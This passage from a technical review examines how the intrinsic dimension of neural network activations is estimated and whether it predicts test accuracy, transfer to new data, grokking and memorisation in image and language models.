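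Schulte and Rügamer therefore measured how evenly the variance of the activations is spread over their principal directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0.69 for two directions with equal variance and 0.06 if one of them has 99%. Across layers, the entropy curves closely resembled the GRIDE curves in the language models, and a similar resemblance appeared in convolutional networks and vision transformers. The Lipschitz theorem does not restrict this entropy, so it can rise. They conclude that dimension estimates mainly reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions.

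Two of Ansuini and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. They generated artificial Gaussian data with the same correlations between units as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The entropy depends only on the variances and correlations, so it should be nearly the same for both datasets. But TwoNN's estimate was far higher for the Gaussian data and kept growing with the sample size, while its estimate for the real activations was stable.

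They also counted the principal directions needed to account for 90% of the variance. This count had a similar profile in trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, but the TwoNN estimates rose and fell only in the trained one. Like the entropy, the count measures linear spread. Schulte and Rügamer found a real resemblance, but nearest-neighbour estimates also respond to curvature and clustering, which the entropy does not capture.

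### A thin strip

The same rise occurs in a simple example. Suppose a layer stretches the earlier rectangle, of length 1 and width 0.01, by a factor of 100 across its width, making it a unit square. This map is Lipschitz with L = 100, and both shapes have dimension 2.

| Box side | Boxes for the strip | Boxes after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
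| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Between box sides of 0.1 and 0.01, the slope is 1 for the strip and 2 for the square, so someone fitting a line over that range would report that the layer had doubled the dimension. Below 0.01, both slopes are 2. The theorem still holds, because it compares the 100 boxes needed to cover the square at a side of 0.1 with the 10,000 needed to cover the strip at a side of 0.001. The entropy also rises, from about 0.001 to 0.69.

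TwoNN behaves the same way if the strip is narrow compared with the spacing of the points. With 1,000 random points on a strip 0.00001 wide, the nearest neighbour is on average about 0.0005 away, or 50 times the strip's width. TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1 for the strip and about 2 once a layer has stretched it into a square.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes the same argument using an elongated manifold. Its experiments used convolutional networks trained on artificial data that lacked such dominant but irrelevant directions. The paper estimated dimension from how the average nearest-neighbour distance shrinks as the sample grows, and these estimates fell steadily with depth.

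Ansuini and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. In their small network for MNIST digits, the dimension estimates did not rise in the early layers. They then brightened each image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels, which stretches the data along a single direction. The TwoNN estimate for the inputs dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, and its estimates rose in the early layers before falling.

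The true dimension of the inputs cannot have dropped. The random change in brightness could be arbitrarily close to zero, so the closure of the new set of possible images contains every original image. The new set's box-counting dimension is therefore at least as high as the original's. The early layers most likely reduced the effect of brightness, which made TwoNN's estimate reflect the other differences between the digits again.

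This experiment supports interpreting an estimate as the number of directions in which activations vary noticeably at the scale of the distances between neighbours. If so, the early rise is informative because it can show a network suppressing a dominant feature unrelated to the label. Schulte and Rügamer also think such a consistent pattern must reflect something real about the activations, but they object to calling it a change in dimension.

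Even when the estimate at one layer is low, variation that the estimator misses may still affect the network's output. The estimator misses the strip's width at coarse scales, but the next layer can stretch that width until it accounts for most of the variation.

Schulte and Rügamer propose a minimum test for future estimators: their values should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is a reasonable requirement for an estimator of the limiting dimension, but it is hard to meet. No method can reliably distinguish 1,000 points on a narrow enough strip from points on a line, so any method that correctly gives 1 for a line and 2 for a square will fail the test when a layer stretches such a strip into a square.

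A finite-scale dimension needs a stated scale. *Complexity and Stability of Neural Activity Across Aging and Neurodegenerative Disease* (2026) includes the scale in its definition, which uses the smallest number of balls of a chosen radius ε that can cover all but a share τ of the probability, where τ is a chosen tolerance. In the earlier example with 99% of the probability on a segment and 1% in a square, setting τ to 0.01 would exclude the whole square.

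It makes sense to state ε as a fraction of a typical distance between activations in the layer, because doubling every activation can sharply increase the number of fixed-size boxes needed to cover them without changing their shape. Nearest-neighbour ratios avoid this problem, but the scale at which they measure dimension depends on the number of points sampled, because adding points brings neighbours closer.

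### Local and global regimes

Even a carefully stated range of box sizes can cover two different kinds of structure. In a simple example, 100 squares, each 0.0001 across, are spaced 0.01 apart in a row of length 1. Each square stands for one word, and the points inside it are that word's activations in different contexts. Between box sides of 0.1 and 0.01, the count goes from 10 to 100, so the slope is 1, the dimension of the row. From 0.01 down to 0.0001, the count stays at 100 because one box covers each word, so the slope is 0. From 0.0001 to 0.00001, the count rises to 10,000, so the slope is 2, the dimension of the squares. Each slope is correct for its range, but only the last equals the box-counting dimension of the whole set.

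Osman and colleagues found the first and last of these situations in language models, in experiments on nouns. GRIDE compares different nouns in what they call the global regime, and activations of the same noun in the local regime. They plotted the estimates for Qwen3-8B against k/m, where k is the order of the farther neighbour and m is the number of passages per noun. The curves for k from 16 to 512 nearly coincided, with the change beginning at k/m = 1. The match was looser in the final layer.

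Using fewer nouns raised the estimates in the local regime and lowered them in the global one. The local effect may arise because more passages per noun reveal more of the ways context changes its activation. The global effect levelled off as the number of nouns grew, and the estimates for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were nearly the same in every layer. At k = 512, at least 99.4% of an activation's neighbours must belong to other nouns in the smaller of these samples, and at least 99.8% in the larger.

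A peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes and in a sample that mixed several parts of speech. This is good evidence that the peak does not come from a switch between regimes, unlike the second, sharper peak that Osman and colleagues found in the last layers near the transition. The middle-layer peak may still have a different cause in each regime, because a layer could separate a word's contexts and spread out the words themselves by different means.

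A single estimate from ordinary text mixes the regimes. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, a word that makes up 5% of the text has 500 activations, so at k = 64 all the neighbours of one of them may come from the same word. For a word that occurs ten times, both the 32nd and 64th neighbours must come from other words. The estimate then reflects both how the activations of common words vary across contexts and how those of rare words are arranged. Osman and colleagues recommend checking what share of each activation's neighbours come from the same word before comparing estimates from different samples.

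## Do networks with lower-dimensional activations perform better on test data?

Image networks with lower-dimensional activations in the final layer usually have higher test accuracy. Even a very inaccurate estimate of the dimension can be useful if it ranks networks in roughly the right order. But researchers have tested the link between dimension and accuracy with spanning trees, nearest neighbours and linear measures rather than box counting. The networks they compared usually also differed in size, training or regularisation, any of which could change both the dimension and the accuracy.

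### Self-supervised encoders

Mordacq and colleagues made the closest test of box-counting dimension. Their method, IdEst, uses spanning trees, which recover the upper box dimension when the sample is large and evenly spread enough. They applied it to self-supervised encoders, image networks that learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by learning to produce similar activations for two crops of the same photograph.

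Researchers usually judge such an encoder by linear probing. They freeze its weights, train a linear classifier on its activations using labelled images, and measure that classifier's test accuracy. IdEst, which needs no labels, records the activations that the classifier would receive for 50,000 images and applies the spanning-tree method described earlier, with α = 1. For one ResNet-50 encoder, this took about 2 minutes, compared with 65 for the linear probe.

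Mordacq and colleagues chose spanning trees partly because nearest-neighbour estimators fail on some simple shapes. They placed up to 200 evenly spaced points along a helix, which has dimension 1. As they added points, the spanning-tree estimate approached 1, but the TwoNN estimate grew without limit. With this spacing, each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. Activations for random images are not spaced this evenly, so the example exaggerates TwoNN's weakness.

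The main comparison covered 33 pretrained encoders from 14 training methods. On ImageNet, the Spearman correlation between dimension and probe accuracy was −0.74 and the Kendall correlation was −0.55, so the encoder with the lower dimension was more accurate in about 78% of pairs. The correlations were similarly strong on two collections of species photographs and one of scenes. The clearest exceptions were vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. Mordacq and colleagues attribute these exceptions to a geometric misalignment between a model's image and text encoders that training preserves.

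These correlations pool encoders of very different sizes. In every vision transformer family in the study that comes in several sizes, the larger models have higher ImageNet accuracy. In the DINOv3 family, for example, accuracy rises from 79.3% for the smallest model to 88.4% for the one with seven billion parameters. Parameter count alone would therefore rank the models within a family correctly. It would do worse across families, since one of the largest encoders, trained with a method called I-JEPA, reached only 75.8%. Determining how much the dimension adds to parameter count as a predictor of accuracy would require comparing encoders of the same size.

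A second experiment comes closer to that. Mordacq and colleagues trained encoders with the same architecture on the same images but with different settings, such as learning rate and weight decay, and selected the run with the lowest dimension. For comparison, they also selected runs using three other measures. RankMe is the exponential of an entropy that measures how evenly the activations spread over linear directions, and they chose the run with the highest value. α-ReQ uses how quickly the variance falls from one principal direction to the next. LiDAR is also a kind of rank, but computing it requires the altered copies of images used in training. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of the run selected using each measure from the full pool of settings.

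| Training method and network | Worst to best run | IdEst | RankMe | LiDAR | α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 53.5 |
| DINO, small transformer | 48.4–69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 58.6 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9–68.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 63.0 |
| I-JEPA, medium transformer | 49.0–66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 49.0 |

Selecting runs with IdEst avoided the bad ones in all four cases and came within 0.1 points of the best one for I-JEPA. IdEst did clearly worse than RankMe on VICReg, whose training objective rewards activations that spread over many directions. When only VICReg's learning rate varied, the run selected with IdEst had 62.3% accuracy, close to the bottom of the 62.2% to 66.5% range.

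The training settings may well drive both activation dimension and test performance in this experiment. If the aim is only to pick a good run, the correlation is still useful as long as new runs vary in the same way as the old ones.

The dimension also fell as accuracy rose during training for VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA. This is weaker evidence, because any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. IdEst was also uninformative for transformers during the first ten passes through the data.

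### Renaming the classes

None of these measures uses the labels of the test task, which limits what we can learn from them. Suppose a ten-class classifier gets 100% of its training images and 90% of its test images right. If we shift its output labels by one place, so that the "cat" output becomes "dog", the "dog" output becomes "horse", and so on, every hidden activation stays the same. The output activations at most have their coordinates reordered, which changes no distances, so every distance-based estimator gives the same result at every layer.

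Training accuracy falls to zero. Test accuracy falls to at most 10%, because the network can now be right only on images it previously got wrong. The gap between training and test accuracy goes from ten points to zero or negative.

The dimension of the activations therefore cannot determine an arbitrary network's test accuracy or generalisation gap. It can only help to compare networks already known to fit their training data, which rules out the relabelled one. This is consistent with the bound by Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, under which the test loss is at most the training loss plus terms that involve the dimension and the sensitivity of the later layers. Relabelling raises the training loss and leaves the other terms unchanged.

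Fitting the training data is still not always enough for good test performance. Suppose the later layers give the correct label within a tiny ball around each training activation and the shifted label everywhere else. The earlier layers and their activations are unchanged, and training accuracy is still 100%, but the network now mislabels nearly all the test images it used to get right. These later layers would be extremely sensitive to small changes in the activations, which is why the bound needs a Lipschitz constant as well as a dimension. A linear classifier on the last hidden layer is much less able to behave this way, which is one reason to measure the dimension there.

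Linear probing avoids the relabelling problem because it trains a new classifier on whatever labels the task uses. But an encoder's accuracy still depends on the task. Mordacq and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2 encoders with the same architecture, ViT-L/14. CLIP scored higher on scenes (84.8% against 82.8%) but lower on one of the species datasets (59.8% against 71.3%). A dimension computed once, on ImageNet, ranks the two encoders the same way for every task, so its ranking must be wrong for one of these. Mordacq and colleagues did find strong correlations between the dimension on ImageNet and accuracy on several other datasets, which is possible because encoders that do well on one image task usually do well on others.

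### Supervised image classifiers

The best-known evidence comes from Ansuini and colleagues, who compared 14 pretrained ImageNet classifiers in 2019. They ran TwoNN on the last hidden layer with about 2,000 training images from all categories. The dimension estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and their Pearson correlation with top-five test error was 0.94. Among the five ResNets, it was 0.99.

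Those five ResNets have between 18 and 152 layers, and the deeper ones are more accurate, so the number of layers also ranks them perfectly by accuracy. AlexNet has both the highest dimension and by far the highest error, and one extreme point can greatly strengthen a Pearson correlation. ImageNet classifiers of this generation also do not all fit their training images perfectly, so test accuracy partly reflects how well each one fits them.

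Ansuini and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels is better controlled. They gave each MNIST image a random label and trained a small network until it had memorised them all. Shuffling gives different labels to images of the same digit, so the network cannot learn a rule that generalises. With the correct labels, the TwoNN estimate fell towards the output layer. With shuffled labels, it grew in the second half of the network and nearly reached its ceiling of ten, the number of output units. The two networks had the same architecture, were trained on the same images and fitted their training labels, so neither size nor a poor fit can explain the difference. However, the experiment compares a network that generalises well with one that cannot generalise at all, whereas someone choosing between two working networks needs to detect a difference of a few percentage points in test accuracy.

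*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared newer classifiers, mainly from the ConvNeXt family. It estimated dimension by maximum likelihood on activations for images from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which also contains brain scans of people viewing those images. When the estimates used 100 neighbours per point, networks with lower-dimensional activations tended to perform better on ImageNet. Their activations also tended to agree more closely with the brain, measured by how well a linear model could predict the scans from the activations. The correlations were weaker but still significant in a pool of 51 networks with four architectures.

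Network size could also explain why lower dimensions go with better performance. The logarithm of the parameter count had a correlation of −0.756 with dimension and 0.949 with ImageNet performance. If size were the only link between dimension and performance, and all the relationships were linear, the two would still have a correlation of about −0.756 × 0.949, or −0.72. Networks pretrained on larger datasets also had lower dimensions and better performance. Yu, Ma and colleagues suggest that a lower dimension helps explain the benefits of scale, but the same numbers would arise if scale improved accuracy in some other way and lowered the dimension as a side effect.

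The correlations were strongest for small neighbourhoods. They weakened for larger ones and in some analyses changed sign. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, had found the opposite in ResNets, where larger neighbourhoods predicted the generalisation gap better. The two results may be compatible, because the ResNet analysis estimated a dimension for each class separately, so even its 500-neighbour estimates used only images of the same class. In a mixed collection of photographs, a large neighbourhood includes different kinds of scene. The most predictive estimates in both studies could therefore be those that describe variation among similar images.

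### Regularisation and grokking

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained only ResNet-18 networks, so architecture did not vary. They varied either weight decay, which penalises large weights, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. All the networks fitted their CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training images, so the relabelling problem does not arise.

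Stronger regularisation of either kind lowered the TwoNN estimate of dimension for the last layer on validation images. Validation accuracy rose at first, but fell when the regularisation became too strong, even though the dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Choosing the network with the lowest dimension would therefore have meant picking an over-regularised one.

Brown and colleagues also looked at the highest dimension estimate across all layers, which in these image networks always came after the first block of layers. This peak dropped sharply soon after regularisation passed its best value. They suggest the early layers could then no longer extract sufficiently varied features, especially on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Networks with a higher ratio of peak dimension to final dimension tended to be more accurate. Regularisation still varied across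 these networks, though, so it may have caused the changes in accuracy and in both dimensions. Repeated runs at the same setting would test the link more strictly.

Brown and colleagues' second experiment concerned grokking, in which a network's validation accuracy suddenly rises long after it has memorised its training data. They trained 16 two-layer transformers on division in modular arithmetic, with different amounts of weight decay and training data. In the runs that generalised, the TwoNN estimate for the last layer dropped suddenly at about the time validation accuracy rose. The lowest estimate in each run averaged 8.53 for the transformers that generalised and 16.16 for those that had not generalised after 40,000 training steps.

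The difference between those averages is hard to interpret, because weight decay affects whether grokking happens and also lowered the dimension in the image experiments. The timing within a run is better evidence, because weight decay and the amount of data are fixed and a slow drift over training would not produce two sudden changes at once. But the network may have switched from memorising answers to computing them, changing both quantities. In some runs with little training data, the dimension spiked at the start of grokking before it fell, so a rising estimate is not always a bad sign.

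Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) found in *Less is More* that the dimension estimate can reveal grokking from the training inputs alone. They used a local version of TwoNN, running the estimator separately on the nearest neighbours of each token's activation and averaging the results. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 197, using 10% to 50% of all possible sums and five random seeds for each amount.

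The local dimension rose during the first few thousand steps in every run. It then dropped in the runs that generalised, and stayed mostly flat in those trained on 10% or 15% of the sums, which did not generalise within 60,000 steps. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in all the runs, so it could not distinguish the two groups. Ruppik and colleagues report that the drop began at the same time as the rise in validation accuracy, although they describe it as a prediction of grokking. The drop is more useful for detecting generalisation without held-out examples.

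Strictly, the activations have box-counting dimension zero throughout, because there are only 197², or 38,809, possible sums and any finite set has dimension zero. The drop in the estimate reflects a change in how the activations are arranged at the distances the estimator uses.

### Fine-tuned language models

Ruppik and colleagues also tested whether the local dimension could replace a validation set during fine-tuning. They trained a RoBERTa-based model to track what a user wants during a conversation, using 20 passes through the data and six random seeds. The validation loss reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop. But accuracy kept improving until about 25,000 batches, and the local dimension levelled off at about the same point, so it was a better guide to when to stop than the validation loss. However, the training used a linear learning-rate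 schedule, under which weights normally change less towards the end, so many other measurements would probably have levelled off too.

In another test, a BERT classifier learned to recognise emotions in dialogue. The local dimension fell from about 9.9 to 7.3 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over the rest of training. Validation loss also began to rise after the first pass, but whether this counts as overfitting depends on the measure of performance. A score that weights emotions by how often they occur declined from the end of the second pass, while a score that weights all emotions equally kept improving until about the third. Stopping training at the lowest dimension would therefore have left the classifier worse at recognising rare emotions.

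Ansuini and colleagues saw a similar dip and slow rise in dimension in the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 network during training on CIFAR-10, but without substantial overfitting. A rise in dimension is therefore not a reliable sign of overfitting.

Ruppik and colleagues caution that their values depend on the sample and neighbourhood size and cannot be compared directly between architectures. They recommend looking at the change from the start of fine-tuning instead. Many of the correlations reported for image networks depend on such comparisons between architectures, although with different estimators.

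### When higher dimension goes with better performance

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) found the opposite for the final layer. Among 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, those with a higher final-layer participation ratio, the linear measure of spread introduced earlier, were more accurate. The paper also measured compression, defined as the logarithm of the final layer's participation ratio divided by the first layer's. The table gives the correlations with accuracy for activations recorded on 2,000 ImageNet images.

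| Quantity | Correlation | With parameter count held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, final layer | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Compression (final relative to first layer) | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| Depth of the network | 0.64 | 0.61 |

With activations recorded on CIFAR-10 images, the correlation for the final layer rose to 0.75 after the same adjustment. These are among the few published results that control for size, and size does not explain them. But depth predicted accuracy about as well as either measure of the activations, and the adjustment does not remove the effect of depth.

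The first two rows show that accurate networks had both a higher final value and a larger reduction from the first layer, which is possible if they started much higher. For example, a network that goes from 100 to 20 ends above one that goes from 20 to 10, but its value falls by a factor of five instead of two. The first-layer value depends heavily on how an architecture processes its input, so the compression result may partly reflect differences between families.

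Yadav also argues that the relationship is causal, because adding noise to the activations reduced accuracy. But noise destroys information as well as changing the spread, so either effect could explain the drop. Yadav also reduced the dimension by projecting activations onto the directions that hold 95% of their variance, and accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points on average. This suggests the discarded directions were not needed, which is if anything evidence against a high dimension being useful in itself.

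The disagreement with the nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree studies arises largely because the studies measure different kinds of dimension. Suppose a network sends all images of a class to a single point, and the points for its ten classes are equally far apart. Classifiers approach this arrangement late in training, a process called neural collapse. The ten points have box-counting dimension zero, but they spread equally over nine linear directions, so the participation ratio is 9 if the classes are equally common. If a worse network places some classes close together, its participation ratio is lower. Yadav trained 11 networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and their final participation ratios rose from 1.9 to 4.2 as accuracy rose from 84% to 95%. In 53 of the 55 pairs of networks, the more accurate network had the higher ratio.

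In practice each class forms a small cluster instead of a single point, and the estimators of intrinsic dimension then also disagree with each other. For ten very tight clusters, nine long edges make up most of the length of a minimum spanning tree. Adding more images barely changes that length, so the dimension estimated from it is close to 1. TwoNN compares neighbours within a cluster, so its estimate depends on the cluster's shape, whatever its size.

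Mordacq and colleagues found the same difference between linear and intrinsic dimension without labels. Across their encoders, RankMe had a Spearman correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, and during DINO's training it rose while IdEst fell. They compare a good representation to a helix, which spans three linear dimensions although a single coordinate locates any point on it. But RankMe cannot exceed the number of units in a layer, so part of its correlation with accuracy may reflect layer width.

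In language models, higher dimension can accompany better performance even with nearest-neighbour estimators, because the useful layers are often in the middle. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* reports that, in five pretrained models, the layers with high estimated dimension are the first whose activations transfer well to other language tasks. Models in which this phase began at an earlier layer were also better at language modelling. That correlation is with where the phase begins, not how high the dimension rises, and with only five models it could have many other explanations.

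Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found a similar pattern with brain scans. Layers with higher intrinsic dimension better predicted people's brain responses to language. Yu, Ma and colleagues found the reverse for images, but they compared different models, while Cheng and Antonello compared layers within a model. A middle layer of a language model may need to retain many features of a sentence, whereas the last layer of an image classifier can discard anything that does not help to separate the classes.

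Joshi and colleagues also compared layers in 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions. They converted each layer's activation into a prediction of the next word to find where confident answers first appeared. In most models, the estimated dimension peaked close to that layer. Larger models tended to reach the peak earlier and end with a lower dimension, and adding worked examples to the prompt made the dimension's rise and fall steeper. A layer's position affects both its dimension and how close it is to an answer, so these results do not show that a model with a lower dimension would answer more questions correctly.

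## Does dimension predict behaviour on data unlike the training data?

Two networks can have identical activations on every input that resembles their training data and still behave differently on other inputs. Suppose an image classifier has one hidden layer, and no image from its training distribution has an average brightness above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One hidden ReLU unit outputs the average brightness minus 0.9, or zero if that is negative. This unit has no effect on the output of network A, but it pushes the output of network B, which is otherwise identical, strongly towards "cat". The unit outputs zero on every image that resembles the training data, so the two networks have the same activations, box counts, training accuracy and test accuracy. But on an overexposed photograph of a dog, A may still output "dog" while B outputs "cat".

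Activations on familiar inputs therefore cannot determine what a network does with unfamiliar ones. If their dimension predicts that behaviour at all, it must be because of regularities in how networks are trained. In this example, gradient descent never changes the unit's outgoing weights, because their gradients are proportional to the unit's output, which is zero on every training image. The weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Small starting weights or strong weight decay make network B unlikely, but the activations on familiar images are the same either way.

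Real models that perform similarly on ordinary tests can also differ sharply on others. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of the language model OLMo3-32B on sums that followed worked examples. The answers to the examples happened to be 1, 2 and 3, but the answer to the next sum was not 4. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Performance on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout training.

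### Transfer to new classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for patterns that could predict such differences in image classifiers. They trained five kinds of network from scratch on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using two training algorithms. For each kind of network and algorithm, they combined four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% training accuracy and had test accuracy between 88% and 95%.

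They measured transfer by linear probing on the last hidden layer, using CIFAR-100 classes, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. They repeated the test on some of the networks with downsized ImageNet images. Networks with almost the same CIFAR-10 accuracy could have very different transfer scores.

The candidate predictors used only CIFAR-10 images. Several of them describe the cloud of activations for each class, including the participation ratio and three measures from a framework called GLUE. GLUE projects the clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. It finds the smallest number of dimensions, N_crit, at which a linear boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time, and breaks it down as

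N_crit = P D / (Ψ (1 + 1/R²)).

P is the number of classes compared, D is the effective dimension of their clouds, and R is the clouds' radius relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. The utility, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network shrinks the clouds without making them easier to separate. With P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 1, N_crit equals D, so clouds with a lower effective dimension are easier to separate.

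Networks with a lower effective dimension, utility or participation ratio transferred worse to new classes. This pattern held across architectures, network sizes, training algorithms and both sets of new classes, and also when the activation clouds came from training images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted transfer only weakly and inconsistently.

Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with a low effective dimension have overspecialised, relying on a few features that suit the training classes. This could hurt transfer if, in an extreme case, a network sent every image, familiar or new, to one of ten points. A linear classifier can give each point only one label, so it could recognise at most ten of the 100 new classes. Its accuracy would be at most 10% if the classes were equally common. However, the measurements cover only familiar images, and a network that compresses those need not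 compress new ones. The correlation suggests that trained networks tend to compress both.

A high dimension alone is not enough for good transfer. Untrained networks generalise poorly even though their activations for each class have a very high dimension, so the comparison applies only to networks that perform similarly on data like the training data.

The relationship also disappeared under a different kind of shift, in which the new images were CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, fog or other corruptions. The classes stayed the same, and the networks needed no new classifier. Ordinary CIFAR-10 test accuracy was then the best predictor, though not always reliable.

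### How effective dimension differs from a box count

The definition of effective dimension does not involve a limit at small scales. Chou and colleagues compute it from 50 activations per class, for two classes at a time, and average over repeated random samples. With 50 points, a box-counting slope over one halving of the box size cannot exceed about 5.6, whereas the effective dimensions they report for pretrained networks are between 6.5 and 13.1.

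The calculation also fills in each class cloud by including every weighted average of its points. A curve that winds through many directions has box-counting dimension 1, but the filled-in shape extends in all those directions and can have a high effective dimension. The calculation gives more weight to points that matter more for separating the classes. The effective dimension also depends on how the two clouds are oriented relative to each other. It falls when both vary along similar directions, so rotating one cloud can change it without changing the box-counting dimension of either.

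### Choosing between pretrained networks

Chou and colleagues then tested their finding on 20 architectures that the PyTorch software library offers with two sets of trained weights. The newer weights have higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that the set with the higher effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images would transfer better to nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction when the differences were within the measurement error or the two measures disagreed.

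The table shows how four architectures changed from the older to the newer weights. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Architecture | Effective dimension | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet X (1.6GF) | 11.35 → 9.19 | 77.0 → 79.7 | 54.0 → 40.5 | 40.4 → 23.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48 → 9.14 | 78.3 → 82.3 | 48.0 → 40.6 | 35.5 → 23.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 → 8.32 | 85.7 → 88.6 | 85.5 → 88.9 | 46.9 → 55.2 |
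| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 9.19 → 10.59 | 78.5 → 81.6 | 42.3 → 47.5 | 27.6 → 28.0 |

The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), all from the 14 architectures for which it made a prediction. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time, but that figure appears to cover all 20 architectures.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In 13 of the 14 architectures, the rule picked the older weights. Always choosing the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The newer weights came from different training recipes, often with stronger data augmentation or regularisation, which could have lowered both the dimension and the transfer accuracy. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to the RegNet family, where the rule was right 81% of the time. For the three vision transformers, it was right in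 only 12 of 27 comparisons (44%).

Wide ResNet provides the best evidence that the measurement adds information. It was the only architecture for which the rule favoured the newer weights, and they did better on eight of the nine datasets. But other measures of the class clouds, alone or in pairs, predicted correctly between 62% and 76% of the time, so effective dimension does not stand out among them. When the team retrained the whole network on the new task, both versions reached similar accuracy, though the network sometimes learned faster at first with the older weights.

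These results are compatible with Yu, Ma and colleagues' finding that lower-dimensional activations go with higher ImageNet accuracy, because a network can improve on familiar classes by discarding details that new classes would need. They are harder to reconcile with the results of Mordacq and colleagues, whose encoders with lower spanning-tree dimensions were also more accurate on species and scenes. But those encoders had mostly learned without class labels, so they had no training classes to specialise in, and Mordacq and colleagues estimated the dimension of all the images together instead of each class separately. A low dimension can accompany good or bad transfer, depending on the kind of network and how dimension is measured.

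### Predictors that use the new data

Unlabelled examples of the new data can reveal problems that do not appear on inputs similar to the training data. In the opening example, a single overexposed photograph would activate the hidden unit. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten predictors that use such examples, testing them on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. None of the ten estimates dimension, so the benchmark does not show how dimension compares with them.

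The table gives rank correlations between three of the predictors and the models' true accuracy. The confidence method finds a confidence threshold on labelled familiar data and counts how many new inputs exceed it. Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer. Dispersion, the closest to a geometric measure, groups activations by predicted class and measures how far each group's centre is from the overall centre.

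| New data | Confidence | Agreement | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.75 |
| Blond men in a hair-colour task (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 |

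This benchmark and the study by Chou and colleagues both use corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Nine of the benchmark's ten predictors had correlations above 0.7 on these images, but the link Chou and colleagues found between effective dimension and transfer did not extend to them. Although the two studies used different models, there is little reason to prefer dimension for this kind of shift.

The failures in the lower rows show that even activations on the new data are not enough to predict behaviour. In CelebA's training data, most blond people are women, so models learn to treat blond hair as a female trait and confidently misclassify blond men. Methods that don't use labels, including dimension estimates, cannot identify these confident answers as wrong.

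Activation statistics may still help to choose between checkpoints of one training run. In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) track summary statistics of every layer's activations on familiar data and on a few examples of the new task. They stop at the checkpoint where the two sets of statistics begin to move in opposite directions. They report that this selects good checkpoints with as few as five unlabelled examples, far too few to estimate a dimension of 10 or 20.

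A dimension estimate can also help recognise unfamiliar data. According to *Less is More*, fine-tuning changes the local TwoNN dimension of a language model's activations differently for different datasets. Comparing these changes indicates, without labels, how much a test set overlaps with the fine-tuning data. This is useful for detecting a shift, but the size of the shift does not necessarily determine how well the model performs on the new data.

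### Memorised text

A language model can also fail to generalise by repeating its training data. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training data and counted a passage as memorised if the model completed it word for word. The models had about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. The 1,000 passages were all 150 tokens long, and Arnold grouped them by their number of exact copies in the training data.

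Arnold estimated each passage's dimension by running TwoNN on the activations of its tokens in a separate model, BERT. Part of a website's privacy policy had an estimated dimension of 2.08, and a description of a lakeside town had 9.07. Among passages with fewer than ten copies, models of every size memorised those with lower dimensions more often. With 10 to 100 copies, this pattern was weaker in the large models and slightly reversed in the small ones. Above 100 copies, memorisation hardly depended on dimension.

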